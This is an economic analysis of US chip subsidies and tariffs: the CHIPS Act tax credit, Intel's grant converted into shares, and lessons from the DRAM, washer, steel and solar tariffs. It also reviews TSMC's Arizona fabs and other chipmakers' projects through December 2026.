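If nearly all the spending on a $20 billion fab qualifies, the credit is worth about $7 billion, up from $5 billion at the old rate. A grant at TSMC's rate, about 10% of the project, would add $2 billion.

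By BCG's figures, a $7 billion tax credit is about enough to bring the cost of an American fab down to Taiwan's level. Building and running a logic fab for ten years costs $30 billion before government support, and Taiwan's support cuts that to roughly $22 billion. An American fab that costs 30% more than that is about $6.5 billion more expensive. The old 25% credit left a gap of $1.5 billion, which the new credit closes. These are 2020 costs, though. BCG later put the ten-year cost of a 2-nanometre fab at $35 billion to $43 billion, and rival governments have since raised their support.

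The credit is also large compared with what a fab would gain from a tariff. If a tariff raised prices by 25%, a $20 billion fab selling 24,000 wafers a month at $10,000 each would take almost ten years to earn an extra $7 billion, the value of the credit. At $20,000 a wafer, it would take about five. The owner gets the credit as the machines start work, whoever is president, and only Congress can repeal it.

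To qualify for the tax credit, companies must begin construction by 31 December 2026, a deadline Oxman asked Congress in April to extend. A fab that breaks ground a day late would lose the whole $7 billion. TSMC held its latest groundbreaking in Arizona on 4 December, four weeks before the deadline, which is one reason to be careful about attributing it to the tariff threat.

### From grant to shareholding at Intel

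In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's award into shares. Intel had already received $2.2 billion. For the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a defence chip programme, the government took 433 million new shares, just under 10% of the company.

The grant made Intel's fabs cheaper, and Intel had to build them to collect it. When the government converted the grant into shares, Intel got the cash sooner and no longer had to meet construction milestones, while existing shareholders gave up a tenth of the company. Taxpayers may well make a profit, but selling shares does not make Intel's next fab any cheaper. Intel can still claim the tax credit, which is now its main federal incentive to build.

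Erten and colleagues see some merit in giving the public a share of the profits, which might also discourage companies from asking for money they don't need. But they object to the administration singling out Intel. They suggest that loans with warrants (options to buy shares later at a fixed price) might share the risk without the problems of government ownership.

### Evidence on jobs and investment

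Erten and colleagues used county employment records to estimate how many jobs the CHIPS Act created. They first compared employment in 149 counties that already had chip facilities with employment in other high-tech counties, before and after June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the act. They then compared the 83 counties that had fabs with the 66 that had only other chip facilities.

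| | Chip counties against other high-tech counties | Fab counties against other chip counties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra chip jobs per county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Extra chip jobs nationally | about 16,400 | about 14,900 |

Adding jobs in construction and supply brings the national total to between 30,000 and 45,000. The study found no clear effect on counties' total employment or output.

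Two economists who commented on the study doubt that the act alone explains the growth in chip jobs. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich of Harvard points out that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers, so the method mostly measures how much chip employment grew where it already existed. That employment grew between mid-2021 and the signing of the act in August 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage, and then stayed flat for more than a year. The first big awards came in late 2024. On one reading of the German data, chip employment there followed a similar path. But Chodorow-Reich also found that American chip employment grew faster than employment in similar industries, and he thinks the shortage and the promise of subsidies may both have been necessary.

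Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale adds that the gains had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, when Intel was laying people off. Goldberg would judge the act on whether the new fabs produce chips, which kinds, and at what cost.

The evidence on investment is no more conclusive. Spending on factory buildings across all American manufacturing rose from about $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion in mid-2024, after inflation, but this includes battery plants and other projects that a separate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, subsidised. I-Connect007's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* compares the industry's forecast for chipmaking capacity with growth of only 11% in the decade to 2022. In the same article, the chairman of Texas Instruments, which won a grant of more than $1 billion, credits the CHIPS Act for new investment.

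### Chip subsidies around the world

Goldberg, Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane, Giulia Lo Forte and Jeff Thurk studied chip subsidies worldwide in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026). They combined a history of the industry, a computer search of government policies from 2010 to 2022, and a model of foundry costs based on wafer prices from 2004 to 2019. They found that government support, mostly subsidies, was critical to the industry's growth. China spends a lot on this support, but not unusually much for the size of its market.

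Their model gives the best economic reason for temporary support. They estimate that a foundry's costs fall by around 22% each time its total past output doubles. A wafer that costs $100 at first would cost $78 after one doubling and $61 after two. A subsidy can support a new fab through the expensive early stage. However, the estimate is sensitive to assumptions about whose experience counts. An earlier version, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, 2025), put the rate at 12% when only a company's own experience counted and 44% when it could also learn from foundries in other countries.

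The history suggests that money alone is not enough to build a chip industry. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built one without substantial foreign technology, and they think this explains why China has struggled to catch up at the frontier. For the United States, this is an argument for subsidising TSMC as well as Intel. TSMC brought a proven process to Arizona, and in October 2024 the head of its American business said that early yields, the share of chips that work, were about four percentage points above those of comparable Taiwanese fabs. The process was already two years old, though, and the first chips were small, which made them easier to produce.

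Goldberg reports that Taiwan was the only major producer for which the search found no chip policies, whereas BCG estimates that Taiwanese support covers over a quarter of a fab's cost. Both could be right if Taiwan's help comes mainly through long-standing tax breaks and cheap land in science parks, which a search for new policies would miss.

### Paying for fabs that companies would build anyway

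Subsidies may pay for investment that companies would have made anyway. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, and its gross margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so it is not short of money. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that government money was "nice to have" but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered most. The increase in the tax credit is an even clearer example, because it applies to machines installed from 2026 in fabs that companies had started years earlier.

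The cost of each additional fab rises quickly with the share of subsidised fabs that companies would have built anyway. If that share is half, each additional $20 billion fab costs taxpayers $14 billion in credits. If it is four-fifths, the cost is $35 billion, more than the government would have spent building the fab itself. Varas and colleagues forecast nine new American fabs in the 2020s without federal help and 19 with a $50 billion programme. On that forecast, companies would have built nearly half of the fabs anyway, and each extra one would cost $5 billion.

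Supporters can fairly answer that a tariff has the same problem, since it also raises prices for existing fabs. Chang said TSMC built in Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government", so the decision was not purely commercial.

### The bill, and what it buys

The $39 billion for manufacturing is a fixed sum, but the tax credit has no ceiling. TSMC's pledge to Arizona stood at $265 billion in July 2026 and rose to $365 billion on 4 December, as Stimson reported. If all of that qualified, the credit would cost about $128 billion for one company. The real figure will be lower, because some construction may start after the deadline or never happen. Erten and colleagues note that the estimated cost of the Inflation Reduction Act's uncapped credits rose from an initial $369 billion to possibly $1.2 trillion or more. They add that officials can control the cost of grants but may steer them to political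 favourites, while a company that claims a credit bears more of the loss if its fab fails.

Subsidies on the scale of the CHIPS Act would also fall far short of Howard Lutnick's target of a 40% share. BCG estimated that a $50 billion programme would raise American capacity by 57% by 2030, but world capacity would grow by 56%, so the American share would stay at about 12%.

### Subsidy races

Other governments can outbid the United States. By 2023, according to BCG, South Korea offered credits of up to 25% on chip facilities, and India would cover up to half the cost of some projects. Oxman told Congress that China planned to spend $142 billion, almost twice the support in the CHIPS Act. If Washington pays $7 billion to close a $6.5 billion gap and Taiwan responds with another $2 billion, the gap reopens, and taxpayers in both places have paid more without changing the fab's location. Global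 Trade Alert finds that subsidies spread quickly between countries and that defensive trade measures often follow.

A subsidy race can also bring benefits. Goldberg and colleagues find that foundries learn from one another across borders, so one country's subsidy can lower costs in others, and buyers everywhere get cheaper chips. They have not yet simulated a race to see whether the gains outweigh the cost. A race is probably most wasteful for mature-node chips, where state-backed Chinese fabs can undercut private ones.

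### Using both

Economists have long recognised a case for combining support with protection in industries like chipmaking. Bown and Wang (2024) explain that where companies learn by producing, governments may hope to win a lasting lead through subsidies or even short-term protection from imports. A subsidy helps a company build a fab, and a tariff gives customers a reason to buy from it.

A tax credit reduces the tariff needed to make American chips competitive with imports. Construction accounts for about two-thirds of the ten-year cost of the logic fab in BCG's analysis, so a 35% credit on construction cuts the total by about 23%. If an American chip costs $150 and the import $100, the credit lowers the American chip's cost to about $115, and a 15% tariff then makes the prices equal. Without the credit, the tariff would have to be 50%.

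The credit does less for mature-node chips, because running costs make up more of their total cost. It would cut the ten-year cost of BCG's analogue fab by only about 13%, from $100 a chip to $87. If the Chinese chip costs $50, the existing 50% duty raises its price to $75, still below $87. Closing the gap would take a duty of about 75% with the credit, or 100% without it.

Tariffs and the tax credit can also work against each other. A 25% tariff on imported chipmaking machines would add about $2.2 billion to the cost of a fab. The credit covers 35% of what a company pays for its machines, including the tariff, so the government would refund 35% of the tariff and the company would still be about $1.4 billion worse off.

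## What earlier tariffs did to the location of factories

All these calculations assume that a company will build in the United States once a tariff makes building there cheaper. Since the 1980s, the United States has imposed tariffs and similar barriers on several industries, including chips. Foreign companies usually responded by opening some American factories, but the number of factories and the cost to American buyers varied widely.

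### Memory chips after 1986

Japanese companies' share of the DRAM market rose from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996) describes how prices collapsed in 1985 and every American company that made DRAM to sell to others left the business, except Texas Instruments and Micron. Micron and the Commerce Department then brought antidumping cases against Japanese companies. In March 1986 the department announced preliminary duties averaging about 40% on newer DRAM chips.

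Japan signed an agreement that September to escape the duties. Its companies would not sell memory chips in the United States below price floors that the Commerce Department set for each company every quarter. In a secret letter, Japan's government also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of Japan's chip market within five years, up from 8.5%.

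President Reagan decided in 1987 that Japan was not complying, and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. The products were laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools, according to Irwin (1996), *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Reagan left out chips because he wanted to hurt the companies that made them, such as Toshiba and NEC, without raising costs much for Americans. By November he had lifted the tariffs on $135 million of the imports, and the rest ended with a new agreement in 1991.

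The 1987 tariffs therefore say little about whether a chip tariff moves fabs. The price floor is a better test, because a Japanese company could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Irwin reports that Japanese companies did open new American fabrication lines for this reason. Census Bureau figures for all chip plants on American soil, which Irwin reproduces, suggest that the effect was modest:

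| American chip industry | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipments | $16.5 billion | $19.8 billion | $25.7 billion | $29.7 billion |
| Capital spending | $2.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Employees | 190,400 | 184,600 | 184,000 | 175,000 |
| Imports | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $14.3 billion |

Imports more than tripled while shipments grew by 80%. Some of the imports were American chips coming back from assembly in Asia, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no large return of production.

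No American company went back into DRAM. Motorola bought unpackaged chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and shipped them to the United States, which avoided the price floor. Several American companies planned a joint DRAM venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and large buyers such as Apple would not commit to its chips. The floor did not apply to South Korea, and higher prices helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai enter the memory business sooner. Washington would now like Samsung to make memory chips in the United States.

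American chip buyers paid for this. The price of a common type of DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin thinks the main cause was a boom in computer sales, but Japan's trade ministry had also pressed companies to cut output to meet the price floor. He cites a rough estimate that chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American ones $260 million. The chip industry gained about 2,300 jobs, and computer makers probably lost as many. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, notes that the floor did not apply inside Japan, which gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over their rivals.

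A tariff would have given Japanese companies somewhat more reason to move production than a price floor. Under a price floor, a company that kept exporting also kept the extra money from the higher price, whereas a tariff would have sent part of that money to the Treasury.

The floor also covered EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, but their price did not jump. American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, and the Japanese share of that market was much smaller than in DRAM. Leading-edge logic chips today are closer to DRAM than to EPROMs, since American buyers have few other suppliers.

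Japan eventually met the market-share target when foreign companies reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992, although their share had slipped to about 18% by mid-1993. Irwin gives most of the credit to the trade ministry, which pressed Japanese buyers, and to the larger presence American companies had built in Japan. The result might encourage Howard Lutnick, who also has a percentage target, but the Japanese target counted sales by foreign companies wherever they made their chips, so Japan could reach it without any company moving a fab.

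Europe is a more direct example of tariff-jumping, which means building a factory inside a country to avoid its import tariff. American chip companies had long-standing plants in Europe, behind a tariff that kept out Japanese chips. Irwin thinks this is why they sold slightly more there than in other open markets.

### Washing machines

The best case for tariffs comes from washing machines. In 2013, after a complaint by the American manufacturer Whirlpool, the United States put antidumping duties on washers from South Korea and Mexico. The South Korean companies Samsung and LG then moved production for the American market to China. Whirlpool complained again, but by the time the United States put duties on Chinese washers in 2017, the two companies had begun moving production to Vietnam and Thailand.

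In February 2018 Trump imposed a safeguard, a temporary tariff against a damaging surge of imports, on washers from nearly every country. The rate was 20% on the first 1.2 million washers a year and 50% on any more. Both rates fell each year until the tariff ended in February 2023. Trump also taxed imports of major parts above a quota, so companies could not simply ship kits to America and assemble them there.

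Samsung began making washers in South Carolina in 2018, and LG began in Tennessee the same year. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Residential Washers* (2023) found that both companies had met or passed the targets they set when they announced the plants. Imports of the washers and parts that the tariff covered were over 90% lower in 2022 than in 2017, but imports of the types it left out tripled between 2018 and 2022.

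It is less certain that the tariff caused the move, because both companies announced their plants in 2017, before the tariff took effect. Samsung pointed out during the investigation that it had announced its factory in June, the same month Whirlpool asked for the safeguard. The companies may have been coming anyway, but the threat of a tariff is the better explanation, because they had already moved production twice to avoid American duties.

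Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot studied what the tariffs did to prices, following washers, dryers, refrigerators and dishwashers through the 2016 action against China and the 2018 safeguard. The American Economic Association's *The spillover effects of trade wars* (2020) summarises their results:

| Effect of the 2018 washer tariff | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Median price of a washer | up $86 |
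| Median price of a dryer, which had no tariff | up $92 |
| Cost to consumers | just over $1.5 billion a year |
| Tariff revenue | $82 million a year |
| New American jobs | 1,800 |
| Cost to consumers for each job | about $815,000 a year |

Dryer prices rose because shops sell dryers in pairs with washers at about the same price, so companies spread the washer tariff over both. Whirlpool and other American manufacturers raised their prices too.

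The cost per job was probably lower in later years. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *ITC Assesses Effectiveness of Safeguard Measure on Washers*, a law firm's summary, reports that prices of American-made washers fell from 2019 through 2020 as the new plants increased their output, before expensive raw materials pushed them up again. But the jobs figure may also overstate the tariff's benefit. Whirlpool, GE Appliances and the one other established American producer together made fewer washers in 2022 than in 2018 and employed fewer people to make them, while the Korean-owned plants gained.

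Duties on washers from individual countries brought no washer factories to the United States. China supplied 80% of American washer imports in 2016, yet the duties on Chinese washers barely affected prices, because Samsung and LG could supply Americans from other countries. A duty on Chinese chips is likely to have the same result, with buyers turning to Taiwan or Malaysia. Samsung and LG began making washers in the United States when almost every other location faced a tariff, and washer prices rose at the same time.

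### Steel

Steel is a closer match for chips in one respect, because other American factories buy it to make their own products. Trump put a 25% tariff on steel and a 10% tariff on aluminium in March 2018, under Section 232. The U.S. International Trade Commission (2023), in *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries*, used a model of both metals and the industries that use them to separate the tariffs from the pandemic and everything else that happened between 2018 and 2021:

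| Average effect, 2018 to 2021 | Steel | Aluminium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imports covered by the tariff | down 24.0% | down 31.1% |
| American output | up 1.9% | up 3.6% |
| Value of extra output | $1.5 billion a year | $1.3 billion a year |
| Price of covered imports | up 22.7% | up 8.0% |
| Price of American metal | up 0.7% | up 0.9% |

American companies that use the metals, such as makers of machinery, tools and car parts, produced $3.4 billion less a year, or about $1.20 less for every extra dollar of metal the country made. These are changes in output, not in national income, and the commission warned against using them to judge whether the tariffs benefited the whole economy.

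Supporters of the tariffs dispute the damage. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour unions, found that steel prices had almost no effect on the prices of cars, appliances and other goods made with steel. This is plausible because steel is a small part of what those goods cost, but a manufacturer that can't raise its prices may lose orders or profits instead. The Tax Foundation's *How the Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Harmed the Economy* (2024) cites an estimate by the economists Lydia Cox and Kadee Russ of up to 75,000 lost jobs. The Tax Foundation, which generally opposes tariffs, estimates that repeal would create only a little over 4,000. Both estimates imply that the tariffs reduced employment, but they differ so much that the size of the loss is less certain.

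The model leaves out investment, so it can't show whether the tariffs led companies to build new mills. Steelmakers did announce large expansions, but in the first four years the extra steel could come from existing mills. In 2021 the industry used more of its capacity than in any of the previous 13 years. A tariff on leading-edge chips would not raise output that quickly, because few idle American fabs could make them. A tariff on mature-node chips might, if the Coalition for a Prosperous America is right that some American fabs lack customers.

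Exemptions also weakened the steel tariff. Canada and Mexico were exempt for much of the period, and the Economic Policy Institute counted nearly 108,000 exclusions. Even so, the imported share of steel used in the United States fell from 35% in 2017 to 26% in 2019.

### Solar panels

Solar panels allow a comparison over time, because the tariffs came years before the subsidies. The United States has charged antidumping duties on Chinese panels since 2012. In 2018 Trump added a 30% safeguard tariff on panels from most of the world, which fell a little each year. Then in August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act created a tax credit for every panel made in America. These are estimates of how many panels American factories could make in a year, measured by the power the panels would generate:

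| Date | American capacity for solar modules (finished panels) |
| --- | --- |
| Before the act of August 2022 | 7 gigawatts |
| October 2024 | over 45 gigawatts |
| 2025 | over 58 gigawatts |

The starting figure comes from the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes Action to Strengthen American Solar Manufacturing* (2024), the next from S&P Global's *US solar manufacturing soars, but gaps and uncertainty persist* (2024), and the latest from PV Tech's *Experts weigh in on the state of US solar manufacturing at RE+*.

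The tariffs led to some growth in panel-making even without the tax credit. In response to the 2018 tariff, the Korean-owned company Qcells built a $200 million panel factory in Dalton, Georgia, then the largest in the Western Hemisphere, according to Manufacturing Dive's *US solar manufacturing momentum affected by shifting tax credits*. AJOT's *US solar manufacturing climbed during tariffs, trade panel finds* reports that the trade commission found increases in panel-making capacity, output and employment between 2017 and 2022. Coalition for Prosperous America's *Solar Tariffs Were Supposed to Ruin the Solar Business. They Didn't* stresses that part of this growth came before the tax credit. But after a decade of duties on China and four years of the wider tariff, the country could make only 7 gigawatts of panels a year, and it added seven times that much capacity in the next three years.

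The credit pays 7 cents a watt, and an analyst quoted by pv magazine called it key to the growth in panel-making. One factory in Arizona, which Corning bought from the Chinese company JA Solar, can make 2 gigawatts a year, according to PV Tech's *US PV manufacturing capacity increases by more than 800% since IRA launched*. At full output, a factory of that size would earn $140 million a year from the credit. If it cost about as much as the Qcells plant, the credit would repay that cost in under two years.

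Supporters of tariffs can fairly reply that "Tariffs Haven't Worked Because They Haven't Been Tried", the heading of one section in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *US Solar Supply Chain 2025* (2025). Chinese companies had moved the last stages of production to Southeast Asia, and the government was slow to extend duties there. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Overview of Trade and Policy Measures for U.S. Solar Manufacturing*, the government began collecting duties on panels made there from Chinese wafers and parts only in June 2024. The tariffs also stayed in force after 2022, so the boom came from the subsidy and the tariffs together, and the solar record can't show what the credit would have done alone.

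Within three years, a tariff and a large subsidy brought mostly the final and easiest stage of solar manufacturing to the United States. A solar panel starts as a silicon wafer, which becomes a cell, and workers then assemble cells into a panel. PV Tech's *Are US solar tariffs helping or hindering PV manufacturing?* reports that panel factories still rely heavily on imported parts, that cell capacity is far behind, and that Corning is the only viable American producer of wafers. The harder stages, making wafers and cells, are still being established. They are closer to what a chip fab does, while assembling panels is roughly comparable to packaging chips or building servers.

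Companies also announced much more factory capacity than they had built. In May 2024 the White House counted more than 125 gigawatts of announced solar panel capacity. About a year later, less than half of that existed, although some of the rest was presumably still under construction.

### Which companies build to avoid a duty

Economists have studied tariff-jumping in many industries, mostly through antidumping cases. In *Tariff-Jumping Antidumping Duties* (2000), Blonigen examined every company and product in American antidumping investigations from 1980 to 1990. He found that building in the United States was a realistic option only for multinational companies from industrialised countries, so the overall response was fairly small. Japanese companies often built American plants, but almost entirely because many already had long experience running factories abroad.

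By this standard chipmakers are good candidates. Samsung has made chips in Texas for decades, TSMC had run a fab in Washington state before it went to Arizona, and SK Hynix has fabs in China. But it also matters whether a company can keep its cost advantage when it builds abroad. TSMC can send its manufacturing process and some of its engineers to Arizona, but not the dense network of suppliers around its Taiwanese fabs. The more its low costs depend on that network, the higher a tariff has to be to make production in Arizona worthwhile.

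In *Protectionist Threats and Foreign Direct Investment*, Blonigen and Feenstra examine whether the threat of protection can be enough to attract foreign investment. A company that thinks a tariff is likely may build early as insurance, especially if a factory takes a long time to set up. Samsung's washer plant fits this idea and supports Lutnick's view that a tariff can work before it is imposed, though the threat has to stay credible until the company decides.

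Domestic companies often gain less than they hoped. *Tariff-jumping FDI and Domestic Firms' Profits* finds that when American companies won antidumping cases, their share prices rose by about 3% on average if no foreign rival built in the United States, and not at all if one did. Whirlpool's falling output after 2018 is an example. Intel could face the same problem, since a tariff that brings more TSMC fabs to Arizona also brings Intel's strongest competitor closer to its American customers.

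Factories built to avoid a duty can close once the duty ends. In *Antidumping and Tariff Jumping Divestment*, Belderbos identified 67 production lines that Japanese companies ran in the European Union in 1990 to avoid antidumping duties. Only 31 were still running in 1999. In a wider group of 209 Japanese electronics plants, those whose products no longer faced duties were substantially more likely to close.

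### How chips compare

Tariffs moved factories most readily when the plants were cheap and quick to build, the duty fell on the finished product, few imports escaped it and companies expected it to last. No case had all of these features:

| | Plants | What the duty covered | Main gaps | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM, 1986 | Cheap by today's standards | A part used in computers | South Korea | Five years |
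| Washers, 2018 | Cheap and quick | The finished product and its main parts | Small | Five years |
| Steel, 2018 | Existing mills | A material | Canada, Mexico, thousands of exclusions | Still in force |
| Solar panels, 2012 and 2018 | Cheap and quick | Panels and cells | Southeast Asia | Over a decade, in several forms |
| A broad chip tariff | Very expensive and slow | Undecided | Large, by design | Unknown |

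Chips differ most in the cost of a plant. One TSMC fab in Arizona costs about as much as 110 factories like the one Qcells built in Georgia. In 1987 the whole American chip industry spent $1.9 billion on plants and equipment, enough after inflation to pay for about a quarter of a TSMC fab. *Modeling FDI Tariff Jumping and Export Platforms (2019)*, published by the trade commission, explains why large fixed costs matter. Companies keep exporting as the tariff rises until building becomes more profitable, and then they switch. The tariff needed to make a fab more profitable than exporting is high, and only a company with very large American sales is likely to switch.

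How long a factory takes to build matters as much as what it costs. Samsung's washer plant went from announcement to production in less than seven months. The washer tariff ended in February 2023, and by C.C. Wei's estimate, a fab begun on the day it took effect would have reached full output between early 2021 and early 2023.

A tariff on washers was easy to target because Americans buy them as finished products. Most chips enter the country inside other products, and American electronics companies warned in 1986 that the price floor on chips might force them to move production abroad. A duty that also covered finished products would avoid that problem, but the solar case suggests that companies would respond first by moving the easiest stage to the United States, such as server assembly or packaging, rather than by building a fab.

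The effect of exemptions is harder to judge from the record. Steel exemptions went to friendly countries or to companies that could not find the right product at home, and did nothing for American output. The quotas promised to Taiwanese chipmakers would go only to companies that build in the United States, so they are as much an incentive to build there as a gap in the tariff. None of the earlier measures in the table worked that way, so they do not directly test the idea. The exemptions already in force for data centres and other uses are more like those for steel.

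Belderbos's finding about closures probably applies to chips in a milder form. The owner of a fab has spent most of the money before it opens, so it would be foolish to close it just because a president ended the tariff. The danger comes a few years later, when the fab needs new machines for the next process and the owner may decide to put them elsewhere.

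## What has been built since 2022, and why

Every chip fab that opened in the United States between 2022 and December 2026 was already under construction when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The largest pledges came after that and are still mostly plans. TSMC's site in Phoenix includes both fabs begun before his return and projects pledged since.

### TSMC's pledge to Arizona

TSMC has raised the total it plans to spend in Arizona four times since it chose the site:

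| Date | Total | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four or more further plants |

On 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, C.C. Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump put the new total at $365 billion. Wei was repeating a pledge from July, though several news reports, including Stimson's, treated it as new. The company's Arizona investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). When Reuters asked about the difference, a White House official stood by $365 billion, and the White House repeated that figure the next day. TSMC's figure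 is better because the company is making the investment and its plan still consists of the same 12 fabs and packaging plants as in July.

TSMC has raised its pledge only once in 2026, to $265 billion. Its additions since March 2025 total $200 billion, so TSMC alone has not covered the $250 billion in the Taiwan deal. A 35% tax credit on the full pledge would cost about $93 billion, compared with $128 billion if the pledge were $365 billion.

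TSMC has not said when it will spend all this money. When an analyst asked for a schedule in July, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation". TSMC has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for new plants and machines worldwide in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects it to spend $85 billion in 2027. If a third of $85 billion went to Arizona every year, spending the $200 billion would take about seven years.

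Job forecasts for TSMC's Arizona expansion vary even more than the investment figures. In late November the White House expected 10,000 direct jobs (Boak, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion*, 2026). On 4 December TSMC forecast more than 18,000 employees on the site (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus*, 2026). A day later the White House promised more than 100,000 direct jobs (EconoTimes, *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona*, 2026), presumably counting construction workers. TSMC employs about 3,500 people there now.

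### What stands in Arizona

| Plant | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | Open, up to 24,000 wafers a month | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm and A16, the next generation | Under construction since April 2025 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | 2 nm or newer | Early construction since spring 2026 | Around 2030 |
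| Fab 5 | 2 nm or newer | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction since spring 2026 | Around 2028 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that it contributes to TSMC's profits. Apple, its largest customer, expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If all of these were the size of an iPhone processor, with about 500 good chips on a wafer, they would use 200,000 wafers, or 70% of the fab's annual capacity. Some are smaller, so the real share is probably lower. AMD has also tested server processors made there and plans to make its next generation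 at 2 nanometres in Arizona.

TSMC's planned production date for its second fab was pushed back, then brought forward. By December 2022 the company had started building the fab and expected production in 2026 (TSMC 2022). It finished the building in 2025 but did not move the machines in until late 2026. Wei told analysts in October that production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than the company had planned, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The third fab is due to get its machines in September 2027, according to Chen. If it then takes as long as the second to begin production, it could start in mid-2028, well before TSMC's public target.

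Packaging is further behind. In April 2026 TSMC confirmed that it had begun early construction of its fourth fab and first packaging plant in Arizona, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). In July Focus Taiwan still reported that work on the packaging plant was expected to begin in 2027, perhaps because it was counting from the main construction. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2028 as the reported opening date for both packaging plants in TSMC's March 2025 plan. The packaging company Amkor is building another near Phoenix, which it also expects to open in 2028. Until one of these plants opens, most AI processors made in Arizona will have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

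About 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona once the company finishes all the fabs it has announced there, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the same figure in April 2025, when the plan was for only six fabs. Either the city repeated an old number or TSMC has expanded its plans for Taiwan about as fast as its plans for Arizona.

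### The other companies

These are the main projects of the other large chipmakers, with the latest position each company had announced:

| Project | Announced | Construction began | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel, Arizona (Fab 52) | March 2021 | September 2021 | Making chips on 18A, Intel's newest process, since late 2025 |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | September 2022 | Opening delayed to 2030 or 2031 (February 2025) |
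| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2022 | 2-nanometre production planned for 2026 |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman, Texas | November 2021 | May 2022 | First of four fabs making mature-node chips since December 2025 |
| Micron, Idaho | September 2022 | September 2022 | First memory wafers expected in mid-2027 |
| Micron, New York | October 2022 | January 2026 | Memory production expected around 2030 |
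| SK Hynix, Indiana | April 2024 | August 2026 | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory planned for 2028 |

Intel's Fab 52 is probably the largest new leading-edge fab in the country. Reporters who toured it in 2025 said it has room for about 10,000 wafers a week, or 43,000 a month, though Intel was only starting to fill it. Texas Instruments expects its Sherman site to make tens of millions of chips a day eventually, but it hasn't given a wafer figure.

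These companies have also pledged much more than they have built. In June 2025 Micron promised about $200 billion, including $50 billion for research. Part of the total will go to New York fabs that it doesn't expect to finish until the 2040s. The same month, Texas Instruments announced more than $60 billion for seven fabs in Texas and Utah, all of which it had already built, started or planned.

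### Which projects came before the tariff threats

Trump argued during his 2024 campaign that tariffs would bring in chip factories without grants, and on 27 January 2025 he threatened to tax Taiwanese chips. By then, TSMC had opened its first Arizona fab and was well into building its second. Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and Micron were also building. Micron's New York project and SK Hynix's plant started later, but the companies had announced them in 2022 and 2024. TSMC had also promised its third fab in April 2024. Of the projects in these two tables, only TSMC's fourth and fifth fabs and its packaging plant were both promised and started after the threats.

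The CHIPS Act fits the timing of the earlier projects better, although not perfectly. TSMC's first Arizona fab, Intel's Fab 52, Samsung's fab in Taylor and Texas Instruments' fab in Sherman were already under construction when President Biden signed it in August 2022. Their owners could expect subsidies, because the Senate had passed a forerunner of the act in June 2021, but a worldwide chip shortage also gave them a reason to build. The act's influence is clearer after it passed. Intel had postponed its Ohio groundbreaking in June 2022 while the bill was stuck in Congress, and went ahead a month after the signing. Micron announced its two projects within two months of the signing, and TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December.

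The Census Bureau estimates that companies were spending about $80 billion a year on factory buildings in mid-2021 and nearly $240 billion a year in mid-2024, before adjusting for inflation. About half of the 2024 total was for plants making computers, electronics and electrical goods, the category that includes fabs. By the summer of 2025, spending had fallen to roughly $220 billion a year.

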